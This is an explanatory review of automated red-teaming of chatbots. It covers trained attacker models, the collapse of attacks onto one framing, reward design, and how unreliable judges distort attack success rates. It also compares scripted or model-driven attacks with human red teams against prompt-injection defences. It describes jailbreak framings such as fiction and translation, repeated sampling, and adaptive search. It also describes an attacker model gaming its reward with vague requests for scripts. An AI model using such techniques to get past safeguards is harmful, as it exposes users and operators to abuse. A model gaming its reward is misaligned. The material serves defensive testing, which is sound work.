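The best version succeeded 85% of the time on the training goals, against 34% for the untrained model with the same detailed instructions. On the six new goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, against 21%. Different judges scored the two sets of goals, so only the comparison within each set is fair. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 38% on the new goals, but it wasn't the one the researchers had selected with their validation test. A furniture shop worried about refunds would have a new goal, so it should expect something like the smaller improvement.

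*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) presents AdvGRPO, a method that trains an attacker model and then trains a defender model along with it. PyRIT passes the messages between them. In the first stage, the attacker trains against GPT-4.1, first with single messages and then in conversations where it can react to each reply. With Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker, the success rate in conversations rose from 59% to 90% on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. The attacker also succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three smaller models not used in its training.

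In the second stage, the attacker trains for ten steps, then the defender for ten, and so on. The defender earns reward for safe replies to attacks and for helpful replies to harmless requests, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Training the defender, Qwen2.5-7B, cut the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, another public list, from 18.8% to 4.7%, and of attacks from WildJailbreak, a harder collection, from 86% to 21%. The model kept its general knowledge but answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, 89% instead of 99% on one test and 94% instead of 96% on another. Training against a weaker, 7-billion-parameter attacker produced a less robust defender.

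This combines testing and repair for a small laboratory that trains its own model. But the defender improved much less against a family of older jailbreaks, whose success rate fell only from 39% to 24%. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be because their attacker had stopped producing varied attacks.

### Why attackers collapse onto one trick

By the end of training, the AdvGRPO attacker presented almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel, whatever the goal.

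In the example with 16 attacks, GRPO gives a successful attack a weight of +1.73 whether it is a new kind or the fourth copy of an old one. If the novel framing works slightly more often than anything else at the start, training makes it more common, so it accounts for more of the successes in the next batch. Once it works every time, all the weights are zero and nothing pushes the attacker to try something else. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in many other fields, where trained systems settle on a few solutions even when others would score almost as well.

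Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the effect in three training runs with a success-only reward. The measure uses *embeddings*, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. Let d(0) be the average distance between the untrained attacker's attacks on the same goal, and d(u) the same average after u updates. Then

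attack diversity retention = sum of d(u) over all goals / sum of d(0) over all goals.

A value of 1 means no loss of diversity. After 24 updates, the three runs were at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the attackers had become far more successful. Diversity rose at first in two of the runs, so a short trial might have missed the decline.

A follow-up, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), tested possible causes of this narrowing. The attacker narrowed sooner when the defender stayed fixed, reaching 0.50 after 12 updates, compared with 0.89 when the defender kept learning. This counts against the idea that attackers narrow because the defender learns to resist their tricks, leaving fewer that work. Halving the size of the updates didn't prevent narrowing. Attacks that most resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 points more often than the rest,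 which fits the explanation from the weights. Each condition had only one run, so the exact numbers could easily change. Still, the fixed-defender condition matches the situation of a small developer who trains an attacker against a finished product.

Methods that involve no training can also converge on a few kinds of attack. In AutoRISE's second run, two techniques produced 97% of the 258 successful attacks, even though 40% of the score rewarded variety and coverage. A report that lists all 258 may describe only a few weaknesses, so the developer should group successes by technique before counting them.

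### How researchers reward diversity

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to make the attacks more varied by making the attacker's word choices more random. The success rate fell from 84% to 73%, and the attacks changed more in their framing than in their method, using documentaries and training courses as well as thrillers. A second technique kept the randomness steady without lowering the success rate, but the attacker kept writing thrillers.

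Another approach is to reward attacks for being far apart in embedding space. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distance between attacks depends more on their goals than on their strategies. With one embedding model, two attacks with the same goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it only to 0.65, while changing the goal lowered it to 0.35. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers trained for prompt injection could similarly earn their diversity reward by rewording a few strategies.

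CoFiBreak therefore removes information about the goal from the embeddings before measuring distance. It also has a model label the strategies in each turn of an attack, and gives extra reward for strategies that are rare in the group. It gives these bonuses only to attacks that have already passed an effectiveness threshold, because otherwise the attacker could earn them with original attacks that don't work. The trained attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest rival methods. Although it was trained only against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 71% of AdvBench goals against Claude Opus 4.6 when given ten tries per goal. Song and colleagues also found that different models were weak against different strategies, so an attacker that favours one strategy could make a model look safe when the model only happens to resist that strategy.

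Another method is to change the attacker's training objective. Ordinary training steers the attacker toward the attack with the highest reward, whereas *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains the attacker to produce each attack in proportion to its reward. If two attacks earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, ordinary training leads the attacker to produce only the first, while *Stable-GFlowNet* leads it to produce both in a ratio of 60 to 40.

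Diversity rewards can also make training less stable. Padmakumar and colleagues tried adding one when training their Qwen3-8B attacker. In one set-up, it produced more varied attacks and better results on new goals. In another, which had been the best without the reward, training failed completely.

### Vague rewards and invalid attacks

Training rewards whatever the judge counts as success, even when the target hasn't failed. In an early experiment, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker to obtain malware and used a garak detector as the judge. The detector only checks whether the reply contains code, because telling malware from ordinary code is extremely hard. The attacker learned to ask for a script for security purposes without saying what the script should do. The target often wrote some code, which earned the attacker the full reward. The researchers found no significant cases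 of this after they switched to many goals, detailed instructions and a list of questions for each goal.

AdvGRPO's reward tackles the problem by multiplying. The judge gives the target's reply marks from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), and the reward is

a × (c + d) / 200.

A detailed, harmful reply on the wrong subject, with marks of 1, 9 and 9, earns a reward of 0.09, whereas a simple average would give it 0.63. A second reward applies the same idea to the attacker's own message. It drops to zero if the attacker starts answering the harmful request itself, which happened often in conversations. OpenAI's GPT-Red similarly gives no reward for attacks that break the rules of the exercise.

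Choosing the objective with the same care also helps when no model is being trained. In PyRIT, "the bot promises a refund after 90 days" is a better objective than "the bot says something wrong about refunds", because the attacker model could meet the second by confusing the bot about a date, and the shop would have to read through many successful attacks that it doesn't care about.

### When the attacker model refuses

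The easiest attacker for a small developer to use is a commercial model, but its maker has trained it to refuse harmful requests. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Later results vary widely. When a separate session wrote the attacks, Kang and colleagues saw refusals on 13.9% of tasks overall, but on more than 70% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. AutoRISE's coding agent worked through 150 rounds in its longer run.

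Truthfully telling the attacking model that the test is authorised can help prevent refusals. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which four models were told this and attacked a piece of software. No refusal continued after one reminder of the authorisation. This result may not carry over to writing jailbreaks, which is a different task from breaking into software.

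Asking the target to attack itself does not help. When Kang and colleagues had the target's session write the next attack as well as the criticism, refusals rose to 47.8% of tasks and success fell from 63.2% to 46.2%. Refusals explain only part of the drop. GPT-5.1, running in OpenAI's own agent software, refused only 3.6% of the time, but it wrote weaker attacks, and the success of its direct attacks fell from 85.5% to 60.6%.

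A weak attack and a strong defence look the same in a developer's results. Some programs discard attacker messages that open with a refusal, which catches the obvious cases of a weak attack. To catch the rest, the developer can run the same attacker against a model with known weaknesses. If it finds nothing there either, the attacker is probably too weak.

Uncensored models, which have had their refusals removed, were poor attackers in tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues. An uncensored Llama model succeeded on 11% of AdvBench goals in conversations with GPT-4.1. An uncensored Qwen2.5-14B managed 52.5%, compared with 59% for the ordinary version. Training a model specifically to attack works much better. Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, at first scored zero on AdvBench because it tended to recognise the task and censor itself, but it reached 79% after training with an extra reward for reasoning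 that stuck to the goal. *ADVERSA* fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as its attacker in about ten hours on one data-centre GPU, though the model still refused or drifted off its goal at times.

### What a developer can run with only an API key

| Method | What changes between rounds | Access to the target | Is an API key enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Tokens at the end of a request | The model's weights | No |
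| PAIR and tree search | The wording of the attack | Send text, read replies | Yes |
| Rainbow Teaming | A grid of varied attacks | Send text, read replies | Yes |
| AutoRISE | The attack program | Send text, read replies | Yes |
| GRPO-trained attackers | The attacker's weights | Send text, read replies | No for training |

A prompted attacker is a good place to start, and PyRIT and garak's GOAT probe already provide one. If the furniture shop has 20 goals and allows 20 attempts at each, with one call each to the attacker, the bot and the judge per attempt, it would make at most 1,200 calls. At the prices used for the garak scan, this would cost about $3, or more with a better attacker model or long conversations. Writing 20 good goals would take the shop far more effort than running the attacks.

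AutoRISE's two runs cost $116 in API fees and took about 15 hours. The judges accounted for more than half of that, because three models read every reply. Sending the 200 saved attacks to another model costs only $1 to $3, but those attacks are then static and cover general harms such as weapons and hate speech. To test for false refunds, the shop would need a programmer to make its bot the target, replace the harm categories and rewrite the judges' instructions.

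Training an attacker takes hardware as well as expertise. AdvGRPO's training required four A100 GPUs, a type found in data centres, and paid access to GPT-4.1 as the judge. Once trained, such attackers are fast. Song and colleagues report 0.03 to 0.21 seconds per attack for models on local hardware, compared with 2.6 to 3.6 seconds for prompted methods that call an API repeatedly. A small developer could benefit from that speed if someone else published a trained attacker, but the results from Qwen3-8B suggest that it would be much less effective on goals outside its training.

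## How far can an attack success rate be trusted?

Whether garak gives a chatbot 5% or AdvGRPO's attacker reaches 90%, the figure is a count of a judge's verdicts. Suppose a scan sends N attacks, x₁ to x_N. The target, M, returns a reply M(xᵢ) to each one, and the judge, J, gives that reply a 1 if it counts the attack as successful and a 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average:

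ASR = (1/N) × Σ J(xᵢ, M(xᵢ)).

Both the target and the judge appear in the formula, so a change in either can change the rate. If the furniture shop switches judges and the rate falls from 20% to 10%, its bot may be just as easy to fool as before.

### Keyword rules, classifiers and model judges

The simplest judge is a keyword rule. Some rules look for a sign of success, such as a password in the reply. Others look for words of refusal, such as "sorry", and count every reply without them as a success. Keyword rules cost almost nothing to run and always score the same text the same way, but they mistake some failed attacks for successes and some successful attacks for failures. A rule that looks for refusal words would count "Our returns window is 30 days" as a successful attack, even though it turns the customer down, and would count "Sorry about the wait, I've refunded you in full" as a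 failed one.

A trained classifier has learned from labelled examples to sort harmful replies from harmless ones. A model judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions on what counts as success. A model judge can apply the shop's refund policy once someone adds it to the instructions, whereas a classifier mostly recognises the kinds of harm it was trained on.

*Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) reports that PyRIT started with string matching and later moved to model judges. The model judges sometimes flagged replies that were off-topic or only sounded dangerous, and they missed harmful replies that came with disclaimers and polite wording. At first the team had only anecdotes of these errors. Microsoft's red team and outside experts then spent months collecting and labelling several hundred replies to measure how often the judges were wrong.

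The choice between the three kinds of judge can reverse a result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each. One method, which translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword rule, 62.7% according to a classifier and 2.7% according to a model judge. It ranked best of the eight under the first two judges and worst under the third. When the researchers read one model's 50 replies, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counted these as successes because they contained no refusal.

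The model judge wasn't always the strictest, though. For a method that wraps the request in a layered science-fiction story, the classifier gave a success rate of 0% and the model judge gave 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for most of these replies, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate.

### garak's detectors against a model judge

Earlier comparisons of scanners had reported judging errors. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fujitsu, measured how garak's scores change when only the judge changes. It found that about 82% of garak's built-in detectors use fixed rules. The researchers ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models (a small one from Mistral, a large one from Cohere, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini) and collected about 23,000 replies. They scored each reply twice, once with garak's default detectors and once with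 Grok-4.1, a commercial model given general instructions for judging attacks.

The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of them in six categories. Disagreement was highest in the Misleading category, at 97%.

Disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, so the researchers had another model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 unstable categories. garak's detectors matched its labels 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched them 89%. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they measure agreement with another model. The first author labelled 200 of the replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. In ten of its fourteen errors, GPT-5.2 labelled a failed attack as a success. Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 may also share mistakes that a rule wouldn't make, because both are language models, and this would make Grok-4.1 look better than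 it is.

Even so, some gaps are too large to explain away. On malware, garak's detectors matched the reference labels only 21% of the time, compared with 95% for Grok-4.1. This is probably the same weakness that Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker exploited when it earned rewards for any reply that contained code. However, garak's detectors did better than Grok-4.1 on four categories, including a test of whether the model repeats its training data (88% against 79%).

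A better judge costs little. Using Grok-4.1 for every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing the few worst detectors cost 15 cents and raised agreement from 72% to 82%. A majority vote among three model judges did slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone.

Erez and colleagues also report that scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way depending on the judge. This figure comes from comparing Grok-4.1 with GPT-5.2 as judges, not from garak's default detectors. The interval is the success rate plus or minus the share of replies on which the two models disagreed, which is a worst case because it assumes that all the disagreements go in the same direction. Still, even if a developer replaces garak's rules with a good model judge, the score depends on which model they choose.

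### How judges compare with people

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with human labels on 596 HarmBench replies, each labelled by three people. The judges were HarmBench's own classifier and three small open-weight models. *Precision* is the share of the successes a judge reports that are real, and *recall* is the share of real successes that it catches. The last column of the table shows the success rate each judge would report for these replies, calculated from Gao's figures.

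| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

A developer who used the smallest model as a judge would conclude that attacks hardly ever work. Gao's untuned instructions to the models may explain part of the low recall, and a large commercial model would probably do better. But a small developer trying to save money on a scan might well choose a judge this small.

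Gao then took replies that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them, leaving the harmful part unchanged. At least one of four additions reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of replies for the model judges, but on only 3.4% for the classifier. A single sentence of refusal at the start was enough for 39% to 88% of replies. Two of the three model judges had correctly flagged few replies (16 and 47), so their exact rates are uncertain. Two annotators checked 80 of the reversed verdicts and, after settling five disagreements, judged all 80 replies still harmful. The refusal sentence had also misled one annotator twice. The problem can arise even when nobody is trying to fool the judge, because a model may apologise first and then do what the attacker asked.

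The classifier was much weaker against GCG, an attack that uses the classifier's own weights to search for a string of tokens. GCG reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. If a developer trains an attacker with an open classifier as the judge, the attacker could learn to fool the judge instead of the target.

The same classifier, which agreed with people on 90% of Gao's replies, did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). On unmodified harmful requests, its accuracy was as low as 45% for replies from one model and reached only 58% for replies from another. The choice of replies probably explains much of the difference. To save money, the researchers collected human labels only for replies that a different judge, from the StrongREJECT benchmark, had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The "coin flip"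 result therefore applies to doubtful replies, and judges would do better on a whole scan.

The human labels also showed how often the StrongREJECT judge was wrong. Of the 6,642 replies it had flagged, people rated 1,437 (about 22%) as harmful. The labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, so the low figure isn't due to an especially strict standard. Agreement between judges didn't help much either, because for several kinds of request, four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

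Judges that check what an agent actually did, like those of Chen and colleagues, also make errors, though perhaps fewer. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests attacks on agents with add-on skills, audited two judges by hand and found 94% and 98% agreement. In every disagreement, the judge had recorded a success when the required effect had not occurred.

### Why most alarms can be false

The share of reported successes that are real depends on how many attacks succeed, as well as on the judge. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 attacks and 200 of them (2%) succeed. The judge correctly flags 90% of the successes but also flags 30% of the 9,800 failures, which gives 180 correct flags and 2,940 false ones. The reported success rate is then 31% instead of 2%, and only about 6% of the flagged attacks really succeeded.

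Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of numbers. If p is the share of attacks that truly succeed, h the share of successes that the judge catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f].

The error rates in this example are rough figures that Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) give in *Agentic Security* for the pattern-matching judges in most red-teaming tools. In one of their own scans, most of the reported jailbreaks were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

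A model judge can have much the same problem. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares PyRIT's judges with human labels. One judge uses GPT-4o to decide whether a reply is a refusal, and counts everything else as a success. Its precision is 76% and its recall 96%, measured on a set of replies of which nearly half were real successes. The published figures imply that this judge flags about 28% of failed attacks as successes, so if only 2% of attacks succeeded, about 6% of the replies it flagged would be real successes. Another judge, also using GPT-4o, decides directly whether the attack achieved its objective. It wrongly flags only about 8% of failures, so at the same 2% success rate about 15% of the replies it flagged would be real successes, but it misses three in ten real successes.

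So a developer can't take a judge's precision from someone else's test set and apply it to its own scan. Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which works if the developer measures precision on its own alarms. The shop could read a random 100 of its 3,120 alarms. If six were real successes, it could estimate that about 190 of the 3,120 were. Missed successes are harder to estimate, because the example has only 20 among the 6,880 replies that the judge passed, and a random 100 of those replies would most likely contain none.

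It is also possible to solve for the true rate, using a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues for how judge errors shift a success rate. Rearranged, it is

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (h − f).

The shop's figures give (31.2% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 2%. If the shop had estimated f as 28% instead of 30%, the result would be 5.2%. When real successes are rare, a small error in f can change the estimate by more than the true success rate.

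garak's confidence intervals don't always correct for this, because garak has measured the errors of only some detectors, according to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, and some of the labels came from language models. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies would be expected to produce about 25 hits in 500 replies, as many as in the worked scan, from a bot that never failed.

A second judge that checks only the first one's alarms can remove many of the false ones. Noumi and colleagues consider a second judge that confirms 85% of real successes and 10% of false alarms. In the shop's case, it would keep 153 of the 180 correct alarms and 294 of the 2,940 false ones, so about 34% of the remaining alarms would be correct, up from 6%. If 5% of attacks truly succeeded, the share would rise from 14% to 57%. These calculations assume that the two judges make unrelated mistakes. Two prompts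 to the same model would probably help much less, and Schwinn and colleagues found unanimous errors, which suggest that different models can share mistakes too.

Some attempts don't get a usable verdict, perhaps because the provider blocked the reply or the judge couldn't read an image. Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT recorded such cases as failed attacks. This makes the target look safer than it is, especially if providers tend to block the most harmful replies. A developer should report these cases separately and read some of them.

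### What happens when the attacker tries again

If an attack has a probability p of working on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of K tries works is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of K = 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A bot that resists 99% of single attempts would therefore probably fail at least once against someone who sent the same message 100 times.

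Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition on Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model. They sent it 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak and a common default setting for randomness. When they sent each request once, none succeeded according to any of their three judges. When they sent each one 100 times, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was 100% according to the keyword rule, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the model judge. One of the researchers read the replies and, without formal criteria, estimated the share at about 42%.

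Repetition therefore did produce harmful answers, but it also produced false alarms, which build up in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, 100 refusals have a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm. If it wrongly flags 30%, as in the shop's example, garak's default of five tries is enough to give a perfectly safe bot an 83% chance of at least one alarm per prompt. (The real figure would be lower if the five replies were nearly identical, since the judge would tend to treat them alike.)

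False alarms, which are failed attacks scored as successes, can distort comparisons between attacks. Schwinn and colleagues tested Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and sends up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each goal instead of stopping at the first. PyRIT's refund test does stop at the first, so a false alarm would end the conversation before the attacker model could find a real success.

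The formula is only a rough guide to what an attacker can do, since prompts differ in how often they work. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than the formula predicts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* presents SABER, a Python package that uses a power law to predict the success rate over many tries from a small number of measurements. With it, a small developer could avoid paying for thousands of tries per prompt.

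### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

A published comparison of two jailbreak methods failed the first condition. One method succeeded 89% of the time and the other 31%, and the first method's developers concluded that theirs was more effective. However, they had given it 392 replies per request and counted a success if the best one was harmful, while the other method got a single reply. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

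To test how far repetition alone could go, researchers sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other methods had scored below 60%. A vendor that reports a high success rate for its attacks should therefore also report the success rate for the same number of plain requests.

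Nguyen and colleagues found that two attack methods swapped rank when the number of allowed attempts changed. A method that keeps rewriting the request had a 64% success rate with up to 25 attempts, compared with 32% for a science-fiction method with only one. When each had at most five attempts, the science-fiction method succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting method 16%. The rewriting method also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole change.

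The second condition can fail because of the test requests. The 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but they included requests for tips on adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

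The judge can also make different mistakes on different targets. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two bots, and the judge is right about 80% of replies from both. With the first bot, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so it reports a 46% success rate. With the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. The second bot looks 14 points worse even though the two are equally safe. Similarly, Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had an unusual way of responding safely that judges often mistook for harm.

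A small developer makes this kind of comparison whenever it replaces the model behind its bot. The new model will refuse in its own way, which may change how the judge scores its replies. Even a fix to the same bot can distort the comparison. If the developer adds a line to the system prompt telling the bot to apologise before refusing, a keyword rule will count fewer successes whether or not the bot has become harder to fool. Reading 50 replies from before the change and 50 from after it would show whether the judge treats both versions alike.

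garak's comparative score has the same limitation. garak's *Calibration* defines it as the number of standard deviations between the target's pass rate and the average for a group of recent models. The group contains models of various sizes from several providers, not customer-service bots. The maintainers also change the group from time to time, so a bot's comparative score can move when the bot hasn't changed.

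### What a clean scan proves

Suppose the shop runs 300 attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the shop can be roughly 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, if all n attacks fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, so 3,000 failed attacks would lower the limit to about 0.1%.

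A limit of 1% is not very reassuring for a bot that anyone can message as often as they like, because at that rate, 100 tries have a 63% chance of at least one success. The limit also holds only if the judge catches every success. With a judge that catches 70%, like PyRIT's more direct one, the limit rises to about 1.4%. With Qwen2.5-7B, which caught 17% in Gao's test, it rises to nearly 6%.

The 300 tries must also be independent. If the shop sent 60 prompts five times each, it has tested only 60 prompts and can be confident only that fewer than about 5% of such prompts work reliably.

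Above all, the limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 300. If all 300 were English role-plays from one garak probe, the result is evidence only about other role-plays from that probe. Even 300,000 more of them would provide no limit for requests in Zulu, instructions hidden in a photo of a receipt, or an attacker who reads the bot's answers and adapts.

NIST's guidance document AI 800-3 makes a related distinction for benchmarks, between a model's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy on the wider set of questions the test is meant to represent. Estimates of the second have wider confidence intervals because the test contains only some of those questions. For a red-teaming scan, the wider set would have to include whatever real attackers will try, and nobody has a list of those attacks to sample from.

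A confirmed success is easier to interpret. If someone at the shop reads a transcript in which the bot promises a refund after 90 days, they know the bot can make that mistake, whatever the success rate was. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red-teaming from their criticism because it shows that a failure exists without trying to measure how common it is.

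## Can automated testing match expert human red teams?

Three teams of researchers have compared automated attacks with human attackers since the start of 2025, with different results. People did better in one comparison, while automation led by 22 percentage points in another and by 71 in the most recent. The results differ partly because of how success is counted. When several hundred people attack the same system, a researcher can report how often attacks worked on average, how well the best person did, or whether anybody got through, and these numbers can be very far apart.

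### Static attacks against adaptive search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Some defences change the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any outside text. Others train the model on known attacks or add a filter to detect attacks. Two rely on a secret. One, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the outside text probably caused them, and MELON raises an alarm.

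The developers of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues got above 90% against most of them.

The table shows their results for seven of the defences on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel work and reads text that an attacker has planted. The fixed attack is a single template from the benchmark. The search uses the loop of writing, scoring and revising described earlier, with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the attacks, another model grading them from 1 to 10, and up to 800 tries per task.

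| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
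| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A developer who tested GPT-5 Mini with the template alone would have seen eight clean results, one for the model without defences and one for each defence. The search succeeded on 47% to 81% of the tasks. It may have done better partly because it had up to 800 tries per task, while the template apparently had one. But a real attacker can also try repeatedly, so the clean results would still have misled the developer.

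Successful searches against GPT-5 Mini took a median of 38 to 110 attempts, depending on the defence. More than half of these searches would have failed under the furniture shop's limit of 20 attempts per goal. Raising the limit to 100 would increase the cost of testing 20 goals from about $3 to about $15.

Telling the attacker model how the defence works also helps. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. A small developer knows its own defences, so it can describe them in the attacker's instructions.

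Nasr and colleagues left out designs that choose the agent's tool calls before it reads any outside text, so their results don't show that every defence fails. In most of their scenarios, planted text can't change tool calls chosen in advance, so the attack is bound to fail. These designs suit only some tasks, though. The filters also made agents less useful. With PIGuard, which held up best of the four, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's tasks, down from 74%.

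### People and search on the same 29 scenarios

The same team ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to plant, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. The automated search had also attacked 29 of the contest's scenarios, each pairing a task with a particular model and defence. At least one participant broke each of the 29, while the search broke 69% of them.

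This comparison makes people look far better, but it compares a large group with a single run of an automated search. If each of 100 participants had only a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one of them would almost certainly succeed. Nasr and colleagues point out that the search had no restarts and that its results vary a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have broken more scenarios.

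Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. With so few people and scenarios, chance could easily explain this ranking, and people also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The average contest entry is also a poor standard for comparison. In one task, 9.3% of entries against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a filter, and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how much practice they'd had.

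The comparison is also more than a year old. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well behind the best models, so the same search with a current model would probably break more than 69%. It's less clear whether a stronger model would invent new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues looked through the search's attacks and noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet.

### Scripts and typing on Crucible

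Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found that users who automated their attacks did clearly better than those who worked only by hand. The researchers work at Dreadnode, which sells automated red-teaming, and their data come from Crucible, Dreadnode's free website of hacking puzzles. In each puzzle, the user tries to get an AI system to reveal a hidden string called a flag. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand.

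In the study, automation mostly means scripts that users ran themselves, so the comparison is between people who automate and people who don't. Because users chose their own methods, other differences between the two groups could explain the gap.

The choice of puzzles doesn't seem to be one of those differences. Based on the success rates Mulla and colleagues give for each puzzle, users working by hand would have solved about 48%, almost the same as before, if they had attempted the same mix of puzzles as users with scripts.

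Persistence probably explains much more. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged 8. Site-wide, about 2% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, 8 attempts would produce at least one success 15% of the time, and 472 would almost always produce one. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so extra attempts help less than this, but the scripts didn't need better ideas to succeed more often.

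The labels make this problem worse. Mulla and colleagues inferred whether users had used a script from their sessions, without asking them. They labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session with 10 or fewer as manual, so a user who gave up after five tries counted as manual and a very persistent typist might have counted as automated. They used such cases to train a classifier. Two language models then reviewed the sessions that the classifier identified as possibly automated, and a session was labelled automated if either model flagged it. The models often disagreed, with Claude 3.7 flagging 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagging 881. Mulla and colleagues accept that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

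Counting mixed cases as automated doesn't inflate the gap between automated and manual success rates. In 187 of the 347 cases with any automation, the user had also worked by hand, and 63.1% of these users succeeded, compared with 76.9% of those who only automated. Counting the mixed cases as manual would widen the gap to 76.9% against about 48%. Many users in the mixed cases may have turned to a script only after failing by hand, so their lower success rate doesn't mean that human involvement hurts.

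Skill probably matters too. About 41% of users never solved a puzzle, and someone who can script an attack is likely to know more than a visitor who types a few messages and leaves. The data can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of the script.

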